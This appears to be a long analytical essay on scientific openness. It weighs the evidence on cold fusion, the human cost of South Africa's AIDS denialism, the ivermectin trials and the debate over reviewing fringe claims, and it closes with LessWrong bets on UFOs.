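Fleischmann and Pons inferred fusion mainly from calorimetry, the measurement of heat. They subtracted the electrical power that warmed the cell from the heat the cell gave off. The electrical power entering a cell is the current multiplied by the voltage. Splitting heavy water uses about 1.54 volts of that voltage, and if the gases bubble away, that energy leaves with them. The rest of the power warms the cell. The experimenter calibrates the cell with a heater of known power, then calculates its heat output from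 how much warmer it is than the surrounding bath.

excess heat = heat given off − current × (voltage − 1.54)

A cell that draws 1 amp at 5 volts should give off 3.46 watts of heat. If its temperature implies 4 watts, the excess is 0.54 watts. Over several weeks, that excess would add up to more energy than chemical reactions could store in a small piece of metal.

Ordinary faults can produce the same figure. If about a third of the gas recombines inside the cell instead of escaping, it releases 0.54 watts of heat. A badly stirred cell has hot spots, and a thermometer in one of them reads too high. The cell might also store energy slowly and release it in a burst, which looks like a gain to anyone who measures only the burst. The Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis raised the problems of hot spots and storage, and complained that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few controls. The obvious control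 was the same cell filled with ordinary water, which should show no excess heat if deuterium is the fuel.

Wilson and his co-workers (1992) later examined the published calorimetry in detail. They concluded that Fleischmann and Pons had significantly overstated the continuous excess heat, and found inconsistencies in the ordinary-water data that they could not explain. But they could not prove that no experiment had ever produced excess heat.

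### The missing neutrons

Physicists had a quicker reason for doubt. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, and at room temperature they almost never get close enough to fuse. When they do fuse, in accelerators for example, about half the reactions produce a neutron and helium-3, and the other half a proton and tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The average energy released is 3.65 million electronvolts, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so the number of reactions needed for one watt is:

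1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion a second

Half of those reactions would emit a neutron, producing nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre from an unshielded source of that strength would exceed a radiation worker's yearly limit in under a minute. Fleischmann and Pons did report neutrons, but millions of times fewer than that. They also made errors in the gamma-ray spectrum they offered as evidence, which scientists at MIT criticized in detail in *Nature*.

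Supporters answered that the reaction must produce ordinary helium, helium-4, instead. Miles (1996), in *Anomalous Effects in Deuterated Systems*, reported thirty experiments in which extra helium appeared when there was excess heat and not otherwise. He put the rate at 10¹¹ to 10¹² atoms a second for each watt of excess heat. That roughly matches what fusion would produce, because each fusion that makes helium-4 releases about 24 million electronvolts, so a watt would need about 260 billion fusions a second. But air also contains helium, so a small leak could spoil the measurement. Deuterium fusion also produces helium-4 at most about once in a million times, and when it does, it emits a powerful gamma ray that nobody had seen.

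For the cold fusion claim to be true, fusion had to run enormously faster than theory allowed, by a route it almost never takes, and pass all its energy to the metal without emitting radiation. A physicist in 1989 could have given that combination one chance in 10,000 without being closed-minded.

### Failed replications and two government reviews

On 1 May 1989, Lewis and the physicist Steven Koonin attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Their Caltech colleague David Goodstein later wrote that for practical purposes the affair ended there, five weeks after it began.

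Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that this was far too fast. They say they are not neutral, and two of them belong to a team in the US government's current research programme. Their best point is that most of the laboratories that failed in 1989 were improvising rather than replicating, because Fleischmann and Pons had not properly described how they prepared the palladium, loaded it with deuterium or calibrated their cells. Fleischmann and Pons also reportedly claimed excess heat in only 10 to 20% of their electrodes, while MIT's well-known failed attempt tested only one.

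Those percentages show how much a failure should count. If one electrode in ten works, a single test will fail 90% of the time even though the claim is true, so one failure is very weak evidence. Twenty failures in a row would happen 12% of the time, but only about 1% of the time if one electrode in five works. Independent failures therefore add up to strong evidence against the claim if the experimenters had the conditions right, but supporters could always say that they hadn't.

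In November 1989, a US Department of Energy panel reported that the experiments gave no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. It advised against special funding or research centres but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for carefully focused experiments. Its co-chair, Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the report began with a preamble he had drafted. The preamble said that even one short, valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary, and that supporters could discount any failed experiment as not working for unknown reasons. The panel therefore could not say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

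For its second review of cold fusion, in 2004, the Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers to assess a summary written by researchers in the field. A third were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies. Nearly all thought funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Some researchers in the field complain that no funding followed.

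Messinger and colleagues argue that, with cheap, clean energy at stake, both panels should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that there was nothing to find, much as a court requires proof of guilt. That standard is too strong because nobody could ever meet it, as Ramsey's preamble explains, and because anyone who promised enough cheap energy could use it to claim research money indefinitely. High stakes are a good reason to pay for a test of a claim, but not to keep pursuing the claim no matter how many tests it fails.

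Their complaint about ridicule is more persuasive. In 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, asked in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended cold fusion sooner. Goodstein wrote in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the papers did not get normal criticism. He added that people in the field held back from criticising each other for fear of helping their opponents, and that crackpots flourished. If the claim was false, the lack of criticism made that harder to show.

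The physicist Julian Schwinger, another Nobel laureate, said he was asking only whether any mechanism could release nuclear energy in this way, not whether Fleischmann and Pons were right, though his biographers thought he leaned towards belief. When *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper, he resigned from the American Physical Society over what he called the contempt of the journal's reviewers.

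### Google pays for a second look

The Google programme began in 2015, after two of the company's engineers had concluded that existing renewable energy would not be enough to deal with climate change. Four senior scientists assembled teams of about thirty students, postdoctoral researchers and staff at universities and a national laboratory. *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative* puts the cost at about $10 million. The researchers could see each other's data and equipment, and they reviewed each other's work. They said nothing publicly until *Nature* published their account in May 2019. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive*, called the programme a "stealth effort".

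The Google teams chose three claims to test. The first was meant to explain why experiments like Fleischmann and Pons's gave erratic results. Researchers at SRI International in California had reported in the early 1990s that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held more than about 0.875 hydrogen or deuterium atoms per palladium atom. At room temperature and normal pressure, palladium absorbs only about 0.7. The Google teams got one sample to 0.96, but otherwise their electrodes in water-based cells stayed below the threshold, and the most they could sustain reliably was 0.81. They also found errors in an existing calibration that would have made the loading look higher than it was. They could not properly test the best-known version of cold fusion because they could not reliably create the conditions it was supposed to need.

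The Google researchers tested the second claim much more thoroughly. Several groups had reported that nickel powder gives off more than 10% excess heat when heated with a hydrogen-rich compound. To check this, the Google researchers built calorimeters that worked at up to 1,200°C and 33 atmospheres with an uncertainty below 2%. They generally ran each experiment four times, and designed the work to have a 98% chance of detecting a 10% excess if one existed. In 16 months they tested 420 samples and found no excess heat.

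When an experiment has a 98% chance of detecting a real effect, a null result is about fifty times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Someone who had put the chance of excess heat under a particular set of conditions at one in 100 should have lowered it to about one in 5,000. The researchers conceded that they might have missed the right conditions and published their designs so that others could try.

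The third claim came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a group had reported in the 1990s that firing pulses of deuterium ions into palladium produced unexpected tritium. The Google researchers found no sign of extra tritium. They did detect neutrons from ordinary fusion at low ion energies, at about a hundred times the rate theory predicts for bare nuclei. Physicists already knew that the electrons in a metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge, which makes fusion easier. Much of the later work was on this effect, called electron screening.

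The team concluded that continued scepticism was justified, but that the 1989 dismissal of cold fusion had perhaps been premature. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) noted that there was still no reproducible evidence for the effect.

The researchers didn't need to believe in cold fusion to do this work. By contemporary accounts they had no strong opinions about it, and Curtis Berlinguette, a University of British Columbia chemist and one of the leaders, was sceptical of the classic experiments. In comments that the Berlinguette group (2019) collected, Phil Schauer, a postdoctoral researcher, said they had accepted the risk of reopening a forbidden field because climate change mattered so much. Another, Brian Lam, said, "We didn't find cold fusion, but it was rewarding to discover new science." Of the four things that "be humble" can mean,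 they practised humility about inquiry, without raising their credence in cold fusion. An experiment with a 98% chance of detecting the effect is a good answer to the worry that sceptics won't try hard enough to find it. Sceptics are also less tempted to mistake a drifting thermometer for a discovery.

Google's involvement made it easier for others to spend money on the subject. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects that began in 2020. In 2022 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, announced a programme that put about $10 million into eight projects. The agency preferred evidence from neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles to evidence from heat, because a calorimeter can't show that the heat is nuclear and is prone to errors that look like positive results.

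### The 2025 fusion-rate result

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group published a positive result in *Nature*, and it is easy to mistake it for a vindication of Fleischmann and Pons. The headline of UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) is accurate, but the fusion came from a particle accelerator. Chemistry World describes the device, the Thunderbird Reactor, as a plasma thruster, a vacuum chamber and an electrochemical cell in one bench-top machine. It works as follows:

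1. The thruster fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, and some of them lodge in the metal.
2. Later ions hit the lodged ones, and a few of these collisions produce fusion. The rate climbs as the metal fills up, then levels off.
3. The researchers switch on the electrochemical cell attached to the target. It splits heavy water and pushes more deuterium into the palladium.
4. The incoming ions now have more deuterium to hit, and the fusion rate rises again.

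The second rise averaged 15%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, according to the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*. UBC Chemistry says one volt packed in as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure normally would. The machine used 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt, according to Nature Asia, and Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) judged it unlikely to lead to a new energy source.

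The experiment showed that cheap electrochemistry can measurably raise the rate of a nuclear reaction by supplying more fuel. It did not show fusion from electrolysis alone, or any unexplained heat. Even the lowest collision energy, about 15,000 electronvolts, is typical of particles in a gas at well over 100 million degrees, so the collisions were not cold. Physicists would have expected more deuterium to mean more fusion whether or not Fleischmann and Pons were right, so as evidence for the 1989 claim the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ball says in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that the team has been vindicated, referring to its more modest argument that the behaviour of hydrogen in palladium was worth studying for its own sake.

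### Stranger signals at lower energies

Newer experiments have used much slower ions. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025), whose ARPA-E-funded team included scientists from the Google programme, describe one in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. They fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils while loading the foils electrochemically from the other side, and lowered the collision energy from 6,500 electronvolts to 250. The fusion rate should have kept falling steeply, but it levelled off below about 2,500 electronvolts. At the bottom of the range it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei.

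That number is less impressive than it sounds. The predicted rate drops by a factor of more than 10²⁰ over this range of energies, so any small signal that doesn't drop with it will look like a huge enhancement. A few stray fast ions in the beam might be enough to produce such a signal, and a sceptic would want to rule them out first.

*Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026), a preprint from May, bears on that worry. It reports a levelling-off in palladium similar to those reported earlier in zirconium and titanium. The energy of the protons that fusion emits should shift with the beam's energy, but many protons in the level region had the same energy regardless of the beam's, as if the nuclei had been at rest when they fused. The paper interprets this as thermal fusion inside the metal, but notes that the detector's limited resolution made it very difficult to separate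 these protons from the ordinary ones.

Fleischmann and Pons imagined something much closer to fusion between nuclei at rest in a metal, and their 1989 cells had no beam. When Karahadian and colleagues turned off their beam and left the electrochemistry running, the proton signal fell to background levels. They also say their fusion rates are many orders of magnitude too low for producing energy. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) was offering to license a related method that sets off the fusion with alpha particles from a radioactive source. This method needs no accelerator, but it still needs fast particles.

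Both low-energy papers are preprints. If other laboratories confirm their results, physicists will have to revise their account of how metals affect slow nuclei. A credence of one in 10,000 in some unknown low-energy effect would then have been too low. Electrolysis alone would still be very unlikely to produce watts of heat.

### Was the money well spent?

Google's $10 million was a small sum compared with the roughly $25 billion that governments have committed to ITER, the international fusion reactor. If a working form of cold fusion were worth a trillion dollars to the world, a one in 100,000 chance of finding it would have justified the spending. The programme also produced twelve papers, better calorimeters and a corrected calibration, and it led to the Thunderbird Reactor.

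Frank Close, an Oxford physicist who had helped try to replicate the original experiment, was unimpressed. He said that nobody had independently reproduced the effect and that a vast amount of established science implied it should be impossible. He saw no reason to pursue an idea just because it hadn't been ruled out, and said he would withdraw his money from any company that did. The programme also left the central question open, since it could not load the palladium reliably enough. Messinger and colleagues already describe its experiments as "independent approximations" of the originals, so the null results have not persuaded cold fusion's supporters.

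The by-products are a weak defence, because thirty good researchers with $10 million would have produced useful papers on almost any subject, and quite possibly better ones on a subject they had chosen for its promise. The trillion-dollar sum is not much better on its own, because it would justify funding any claim with a large enough potential payoff.

The best argument for the programme is that it tested specific claims at modest cost, with equipment good enough that a failure to confirm them would count as evidence against them. That was true of the nickel experiments but much less true of the palladium ones. On balance, Google's spending looks reasonable, but spending the same amount again on the same claims would be harder to justify. The more sensible next step is for an independent laboratory to check the low-energy signals with a better detector.

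## HIV denial and ivermectin: when openness has a cost

Google's cold fusion researchers risked money and perhaps some reputation, but nobody would have died if they had continued for another ten years. In medicine, people can die while a question stays open, because they go without a treatment that works or rely on one that doesn't. South Africa's government withheld AIDS drugs while its president considered the theory that a virus did not cause the disease. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people took ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, and large trials later found no meaningful benefit.

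### Duesberg's argument

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He reasoned that researchers could find the virus in only a tiny fraction of the immune cells it supposedly destroyed, and that the body could easily replace the infected cells. Most viruses make people ill within weeks, but AIDS appeared about ten years after infection. He also thought retroviruses generally do not kill the cells they infect. He later blamed AIDS in America and Europe on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug approved against HIV, and AIDS in Africa on malnutrition and poor sanitation.

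These were fair objections in 1987, when nobody could explain how the virus damaged the immune system, but researchers answered them over the next decade. The most convincing evidence came from people with haemophilia, who injected clotting factor made from donated blood. Some batches in the early 1980s contained HIV, so some patients caught the virus while others with the same disease and similar treatment did not. Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1995 that among British patients with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for those without HIV but had risen to 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92 for those with it.

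Duesberg complained that doctors diagnosed AIDS only in people who had HIV, and that this made the link between HIV and AIDS true by definition. That complaint does not affect the haemophilia figures, because they count deaths from any cause. His theory also implied that more antiretroviral treatment would lead to more deaths. In 1996 American doctors began combining three drugs that block HIV, and the following year the national death rate from HIV infection fell by 47%.

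Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, add that HIV satisfies all three of Koch's postulates, the traditional standard for showing that a microbe causes a disease. By 2000, researchers had examined Duesberg's claim for over a decade and found strong evidence against it, which left it in a much worse position than continental drift was in 1930.

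### Mbeki's panel and the delay

In 1999 campaigners pressed South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, to provide AZT to pregnant women with HIV. A trial published in 1994 had shown that the drug cut the share of babies who caught the virus from about 25% to 8%. Mbeki refused, saying that AZT was toxic. The drug does have side effects, which its trials had documented. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, which put every antiretroviral drug in doubt, since they all target HIV.

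In April 2000 Mbeki wrote to world leaders defending his interest in the dissidents, whose treatment he compared to the burning of heretics. The next month he convened an advisory panel of more than thirty scientists and doctors. About half were dissidents, including Duesberg, although very few scientists shared their view. In July more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The panel's 2001 report contained two incompatible sets of recommendations, one from each side.

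Meanwhile the government turned down help. In 2000 the manufacturer of nevirapine, another antiretroviral, offered it free for five years. One dose each for mother and baby lowers the baby's risk of infection, and almost any clinic can give them. The government confined the drug to a small number of pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered it to lift the restriction in 2002. It also obstructed a $72 million grant from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria to the province of KwaZulu-Natal, blocking the money for more than a year, according to Health24 (2008). The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon juice, sometimes as better than antiretrovirals.

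### Estimating the toll

Chigwedere and colleagues estimated how many people died because of these decisions between 2000 and 2005. They compared the share of patients who received treatment each year with the share South Africa could reasonably have treated, then multiplied the gap by the number of AIDS deaths:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
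|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 lives lost, meaning people who died without treatment they could have had. Treatment would not have cured them, but the calculation assumes it would have added an average of 6.7 years to each life, or 2.2 million years in all.

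The calculation for babies starts from 60,000 infections a year and assumes that a nevirapine programme could have covered 5% of HIV-positive pregnant women in 2000, rising to 55% in 2005. Nevirapine cut transmission by 47% in the trial used for the estimate, so the lack of a programme led to about 35,000 extra infections. An infected baby lived about three years instead of the national average of 48, a loss of 45 years. That adds 1.6 million lost years, bringing the total to 3.8 million.

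Most of the uncertainty is in the column for feasible coverage, which nobody could observe. The estimate of lives lost falls to 226,800 if South Africa could have treated only 40% of patients by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have matched the roughly 70% that neighbouring Namibia achieved. Botswana reached 85%, but it has a far smaller population, and South Africa would have had to train many more staff. The 50% ceiling partly allows for this. The assumed number of years gained per patient was probably too low. In a later model reported in aidsmap's *HIV treatment in South Africa has had "astounding" benefits*, people who started treatment between 2004 and 2011 gained 11 to 13 years each. At 11 years, the loss from adult treatment alone would be about 3.7 million years.

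Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a South African province that defied national policy and provided the drugs. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports her estimate that matching that province nationwide could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. The two death tolls cover different years, so their closeness is partly luck. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both put the toll in the hundreds of thousands.

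### Was tolerance to blame?

Gradowski acknowledges that South Africa is a hard case for her defence of tolerance. She writes that, on mainstream accounts, antiretrovirals might have saved hundreds of thousands of people if Mbeki's government had been intolerant of non-viral theories of AIDS. Using her distinction between tolerance and belief, one could reply that the deaths resulted from the government's beliefs and policy, not from allowing Duesberg to do research.

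That reply is right about research. Nobody had to withhold nevirapine from pregnant women to study whether Duesberg was correct. American journals had printed his arguments since 1987, although he lost his main federal grant, and American patients got the drugs anyway. If tolerating his research were enough to cause the harm, the United States should have suffered it too.

But Mbeki said he was keeping an open mind and did not claim to be convinced. His letter about heretics comes very close to the argument that past persecution of dissenters should make us humble. His government's mistake was to withhold the drugs because it considered the question open. In the nevirapine trial, about 25% of babies in the comparison group caught HIV, compared with 13% in the nevirapine group, a difference of 120 per 1,000 births. An official who gave Duesberg even odds of being right should still have expected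 the drug to prevent 60 deadly infections per 1,000 births. Even if a single dose seriously harmed one mother or baby in every thousand, the official would have needed to be more than 99% sure that Duesberg was right before refusing it.

Gradowski's defence is weaker on how tolerance turns into belief. She gives Mbeki as an example herself, but she also claims that when respected scientists acknowledge a fringe theory as still under construction, this "can only" make decisions based on well-established views more likely. South Africa is a counterexample, because Mbeki gave dissidents about half the seats on his AIDS advisory panel, and the resulting disagreement gave the government a reason to delay. Mbeki could have left Duesberg's research alone without giving dissidents those seats. But Gradowski also wants scientists to be receptive to even the wildest theories, and a politician could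 easily mistake a balanced panel for that kind of receptiveness.

It is also unclear whether more hostility to the dissidents would have saved anyone. Thousands of scientists denounced the theory in Durban, but the government kept restricting nevirapine until activists took it to court. Mbeki had used hostility to the dissidents as an argument for hearing them, which fits Gradowski's warning that silencing a theory can increase distrust of science.

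### How ivermectin looked promising

Ivermectin's supporters had a better case in 2020 than Duesberg had twenty years earlier. That April, researchers at Monash University and elsewhere reported that one dose reduced the coronavirus's genetic material in cultured cells about 5,000-fold within 48 hours. But they used a concentration dozens of times higher than an ordinary dose produces in a patient's blood. The result was a reason to run trials but weak evidence that the drug would help anyone, since many substances stop viruses in a dish and fail in people.

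Many of the first clinical studies were small, and most of them favoured the drug. One of the most impressive was a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, from Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt in November 2020. It described 600 participants and a reduction in deaths of about 90%. Because it was relatively large and reported such a dramatic effect, it had a lot of weight in meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies.

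In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found that the preprint contained copied text and that its patient data contradicted its claims. Other investigators found dozens of apparently duplicated patients and some who had died before the study began, and the website that hosted the preprint withdrew it. Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, had published a meta-analysis showing 56% fewer deaths with ivermectin. He redid it without the suspect studies and those at high risk of bias, and the benefit disappeared.

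Supporters still had many other studies. Econlib quotes a 2022 article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson that cites pooled results of 45% fewer hospitalisations across 19 studies and 71% fewer cases across 13. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the blood-pressure drug Vasotec after tests in 2,987 patients, while the hospitalisation studies alone covered 11,190. But adding patients reduces only random error. If researchers assign the healthier patients to the drug, or publish only their successes, a larger total makes a wrong result look more certain.

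### What the large trials found

Three large randomised trials tested ivermectin in people with Covid-19 who were not in hospital. TOGETHER ran in Brazil, ACTIV-6 in the United States and PRINCIPLE in the United Kingdom.

| Trial | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER (2022) | 679 on ivermectin, 679 on placebo | 14.7% went to hospital or had a long emergency visit, against 16.3% on placebo |
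| ACTIV-6 (2022) | 817 on ivermectin, 774 on placebo | Typical recovery in 12 days, against 13 |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose (2023) | 602 on ivermectin, 604 on placebo | Typical recovery in 11 days in both groups |
| PRINCIPLE (2024) | 2,157 on ivermectin, 3,256 on usual care | Recovery about two days sooner; no clear difference in hospital admissions and deaths |

TOGETHER's result was compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in hospital care to a 16% increase. It was strong evidence against the 45% reduction in the pooled studies, but it did not rule out a reduction of 10%. After its first result, ACTIV-6 tested a higher dose for twice as long, which dealt with the complaint that patients had received too little of the drug.

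In the PRINCIPLE trial, patients who took ivermectin reported recovering sooner. But the trial had no placebo, so they knew what they were taking, and people who expect a pill to work may say sooner that they feel better. The researchers also judged the improvement too small to matter by the standard they had set in advance. The trials cannot show that ivermectin has no effect on Covid-19, but they make a large benefit very unlikely.

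### Alexander sorts the studies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, reviewed the evidence on ivermectin in November 2021. TOGETHER's result had been announced but not published, and the ACTIV-6 and PRINCIPLE results were still to come. Alexander went through about thirty early-treatment studies listed on a website that supported the drug. He rejected two for fraud, one for seriously departing from its registered plan, and ten for poor methods. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an Australian epidemiologist who had investigated many of these studies, distrusted several of the rest, so Alexander removed those too, leaving eleven.

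Those eleven trials still leaned in favour of ivermectin, so fraud and bad methods did not seem to explain everything. Alexander turned to an explanation from the physician Avi Bitterman. Many of the favourable trials came from places where people often carry *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm. Doctors treat severe Covid-19 with steroids, which suppress the immune system and can allow the worm to multiply until it kills the patient. Ivermectin kills the worm, so in these places patients on the drug could survive more often than patients on placebo even if the drug did nothing to the virus.

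Bitterman later published an analysis of twelve trials. Where the worm was common, patients on ivermectin were about a quarter as likely to die as those in the comparison groups. Where it was rare, they were 16% less likely to die, a difference that chance could easily explain. This fits the hypothesis, but the trials recorded few deaths, and trial quality may also vary with how common the worm is. Worms also can't explain why some studies found that patients on ivermectin cleared the virus faster. Alexander himself gave only even odds that worms had distorted some of the sound studies.

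Alexandros Marinos, a technology entrepreneur, criticised the review in a series of at least twenty parts. *The Potemkin Argument, Part 20* makes his most damaging point. After Alexander excluded every study he distrusted, standard methods still showed what he called a "clear" benefit, yet he concluded that ivermectin's supporters were badly wrong. He had first used an unsuitable statistical test, and when a reader corrected it, the evidence for the drug looked stronger. Alexander could still reasonably doubt the result, because small published studies can lean in one direction even when each looks sound. But in 2021 this doubt rested on a judgement about studies in general, which readers could not check until the larger trials reported.

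### Should he have written it?

In early 2023 Christopher Kavanagh, an anthropologist and psychologist who co-hosts a podcast about online gurus, mocked Alexander on Twitter for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin. Alexander (2023), in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, accused him of something close to fideism, the view that people should base their beliefs on faith rather than reason. Kavanagh answered politely in a comment, and Alexander apologised for his tone.

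Kavanagh's side has a good argument that readers take a long, careful examination as a sign that a claim deserves one, and that some will remember only that clever people found the matter difficult. Many biologists refuse to debate creationists for this reason. One reader of the exchange gave a numerical example. Suppose 0.1% of people believe a conspiracy theory, and a fair review persuades 99% of its readers that the theory is false but leaves 1% thinking there may be something in it. If everyone reads the review, belief rises tenfold. Mistakes in a review can also give a theory's supporters new material, as Marinos's series illustrates with Alexander's mistakes about ivermectin.

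Openness also takes time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gets emails every day from people with mistaken theories of quantum mechanics, said he could not write 25,000 words in reply to each. He has to judge the theories quickly, and some of his correspondents would do better to trust the experts.

Alexander answered partly with a personal story. As a teenager he believed in Atlantis after reading Graham Hancock, a popular writer on lost civilisations. He learned to scuba dive and saw what looked like underwater pyramids. The sceptics he consulted called believers stupid or racist and did not explain the pyramids. He eventually learned enough geology to see how rocks that look artificial can form naturally, but he says the sceptics' failure to explain this delayed him by about five years. Kavanagh doubted that diving was a good way to investigate, because an untrained visitor would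 probably come away with the wrong impression. Alexander's story partly supports this, since the dive strengthened his false belief and he needed someone who knew about rocks to explain what he had seen.

Alexander's argument about ivermectin does not depend on the anecdote. *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* says Kavanagh claimed that the authorities would have adopted ivermectin if studies had supported it. Alexander replied that about thirty studies did support it, that the first meta-analyses were favourable, and that several countries, mostly in Latin America, had adopted it. Someone who had read those studies and then heard there was "no evidence" would reasonably conclude that the speaker was ignorant or lying. He also thought that people need practice in weighing evidence, and that questions on which experts strongly agree are good for this because people can check their answers.

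The two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who is reading. If hardly anyone has heard of a claim, a fair review can do harm, as the tenfold example shows. But suppose 200 of every 1,000 readers already think ivermectin works, and the review changes the minds of 50 of them but persuades 8 of the others that it might. That leaves 158 who think it works or might work, down from 200. By November 2021 US senators had promoted the drug on television and American pharmacies had filled more than 88,000 prescriptions in a single week, so silence from one blogger would not have kept it obscure.

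In six online experiments published in 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested public rebuttals of science denial. People's attitudes toward vaccination, for example, worsened after they heard someone deny the science. A reply that gave the facts or exposed the denier's rhetorical tricks reduced the damage, and Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired. This supports Alexander where the audience has already heard the claim. But everyone in those comparisons had heard the denier first, so the results don't show that writing about an obscure theory is harmless.

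Advice to "trust the experts" would have worked for ivermectin if people had known which experts to follow. By the end of March 2021 the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency had advised against using it for Covid-19 outside trials. But supporters could point to peer-reviewed papers and to Pierre Kory, a critical-care specialist who had recommended it to a Senate committee. News organisations did not always help. In September 2021 *Rolling Stone* repeated a doctor's claim that ivermectin overdoses were crowding gunshot victims out of Oklahoma hospitals, but a hospital where he had worked said it had treated no such overdoses.

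In his follow-up, Alexander agreed that most people should usually trust experts over their own judgement, which put him closer to Kavanagh than his first reply suggests. He still thought someone should explain why the experts were right. Duesberg's critics had done that for HIV years before Mbeki called his panel, so an explanation was already available to South Africa's government.

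## The UFO bets on LessWrong

Offering a bet is a faster way to challenge confident people than writing a 25,000-word review like Alexander's. In June 2023 a LessWrong user called RatsWrongAboutUAP offered sceptics money to bet on UFOs, which the US government calls "unidentified anomalous phenomena" (UAP). The user suspected that rationalists were overconfident that every UFO has a mundane explanation. LessWrong was then discussing allegations about hidden non-human craft made by David Grusch, a former intelligence officer who was passing on what other people had told him.

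### The terms

RatsWrongAboutUAP planned to hand out $5,000 to $10,000 in bets. LessWrong members proposed odds and a maximum payout. If RatsWrongAboutUAP accepted a member's offer, the member got the money immediately and owed the much larger payout only if they lost. Members would lose if, within five years, they came to think it more than 50% likely that at least one UFO case had an explanation outside the current scientific picture, such as aliens or time travellers. They didn't have to agree on which explanation was right.

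One onlooker called the offer a stunt and gave it about a 15% chance of being genuine. The onlooker raised that estimate to 70% after an established member named simon confirmed receiving roughly $2,000 in return for a promise of $100,000. Another member accepted £25 at 70 to 1, apparently paid as a Korean dinner.

RatsWrongAboutUAP later reported paying $4,864 to nine bettors, and from then on demanded odds of at least 150 to 1. Yudkowsky agreed to those odds in July, staking $150,000 against $1,000. He excluded anything first seen after 19 July 2023, because he did not want to pay out over objects that a secret AI project might build. He praised his opponent for following "exactly the proper procedure" to show that they really thought he was wrong.

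### From odds to probabilities

Yudkowsky gains $1,000 if he wins and loses $150,000 if he doesn't. If p is his chance of losing, the bet breaks even when

1,000 × (1 − p) = 150,000 × p

which gives p = 1/151, or about 0.66%. The same sum for other odds that members offered or discussed gives:

| Odds | Believer's stake to win $100,000 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | $5,000 | 4.8% |
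| 50 to 1 | $2,000 | 2.0% |
| 100 to 1 | $1,000 | 1.0% |
| 150 to 1 | $667 | 0.66% |
| 200 to 1 | $500 | 0.50% |

If money were all that mattered, a sceptic should accept a bet whenever they think their chance of losing is below the break-even figure. Accepting therefore shows that their estimate is below that figure, but not how far below. One member who offered to bet at 50 to 1 put the chance of a non-mundane explanation at about 1 in 20,000, roughly four hundred times lower than the break-even figure.

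### Why accepted odds are not credences

The time limit makes the largest difference. A sceptic loses only if UFOs have an exotic explanation and convincing evidence of it arrives before the deadline:

chance of losing = credence in an exotic explanation × chance that proof arrives in time

Someone who assigns a 5% chance to aliens, and a 10% chance to proof by 2028 if they exist, would put their chance of losing the bet at 0.5%. That person could sensibly take Yudkowsky's side, even though most of his fellow sceptics would find the 5% estimate eccentric. One commenter similarly gave the strange hypotheses more than a 0.5% chance but thought it much less likely that anyone would confirm one within five years.

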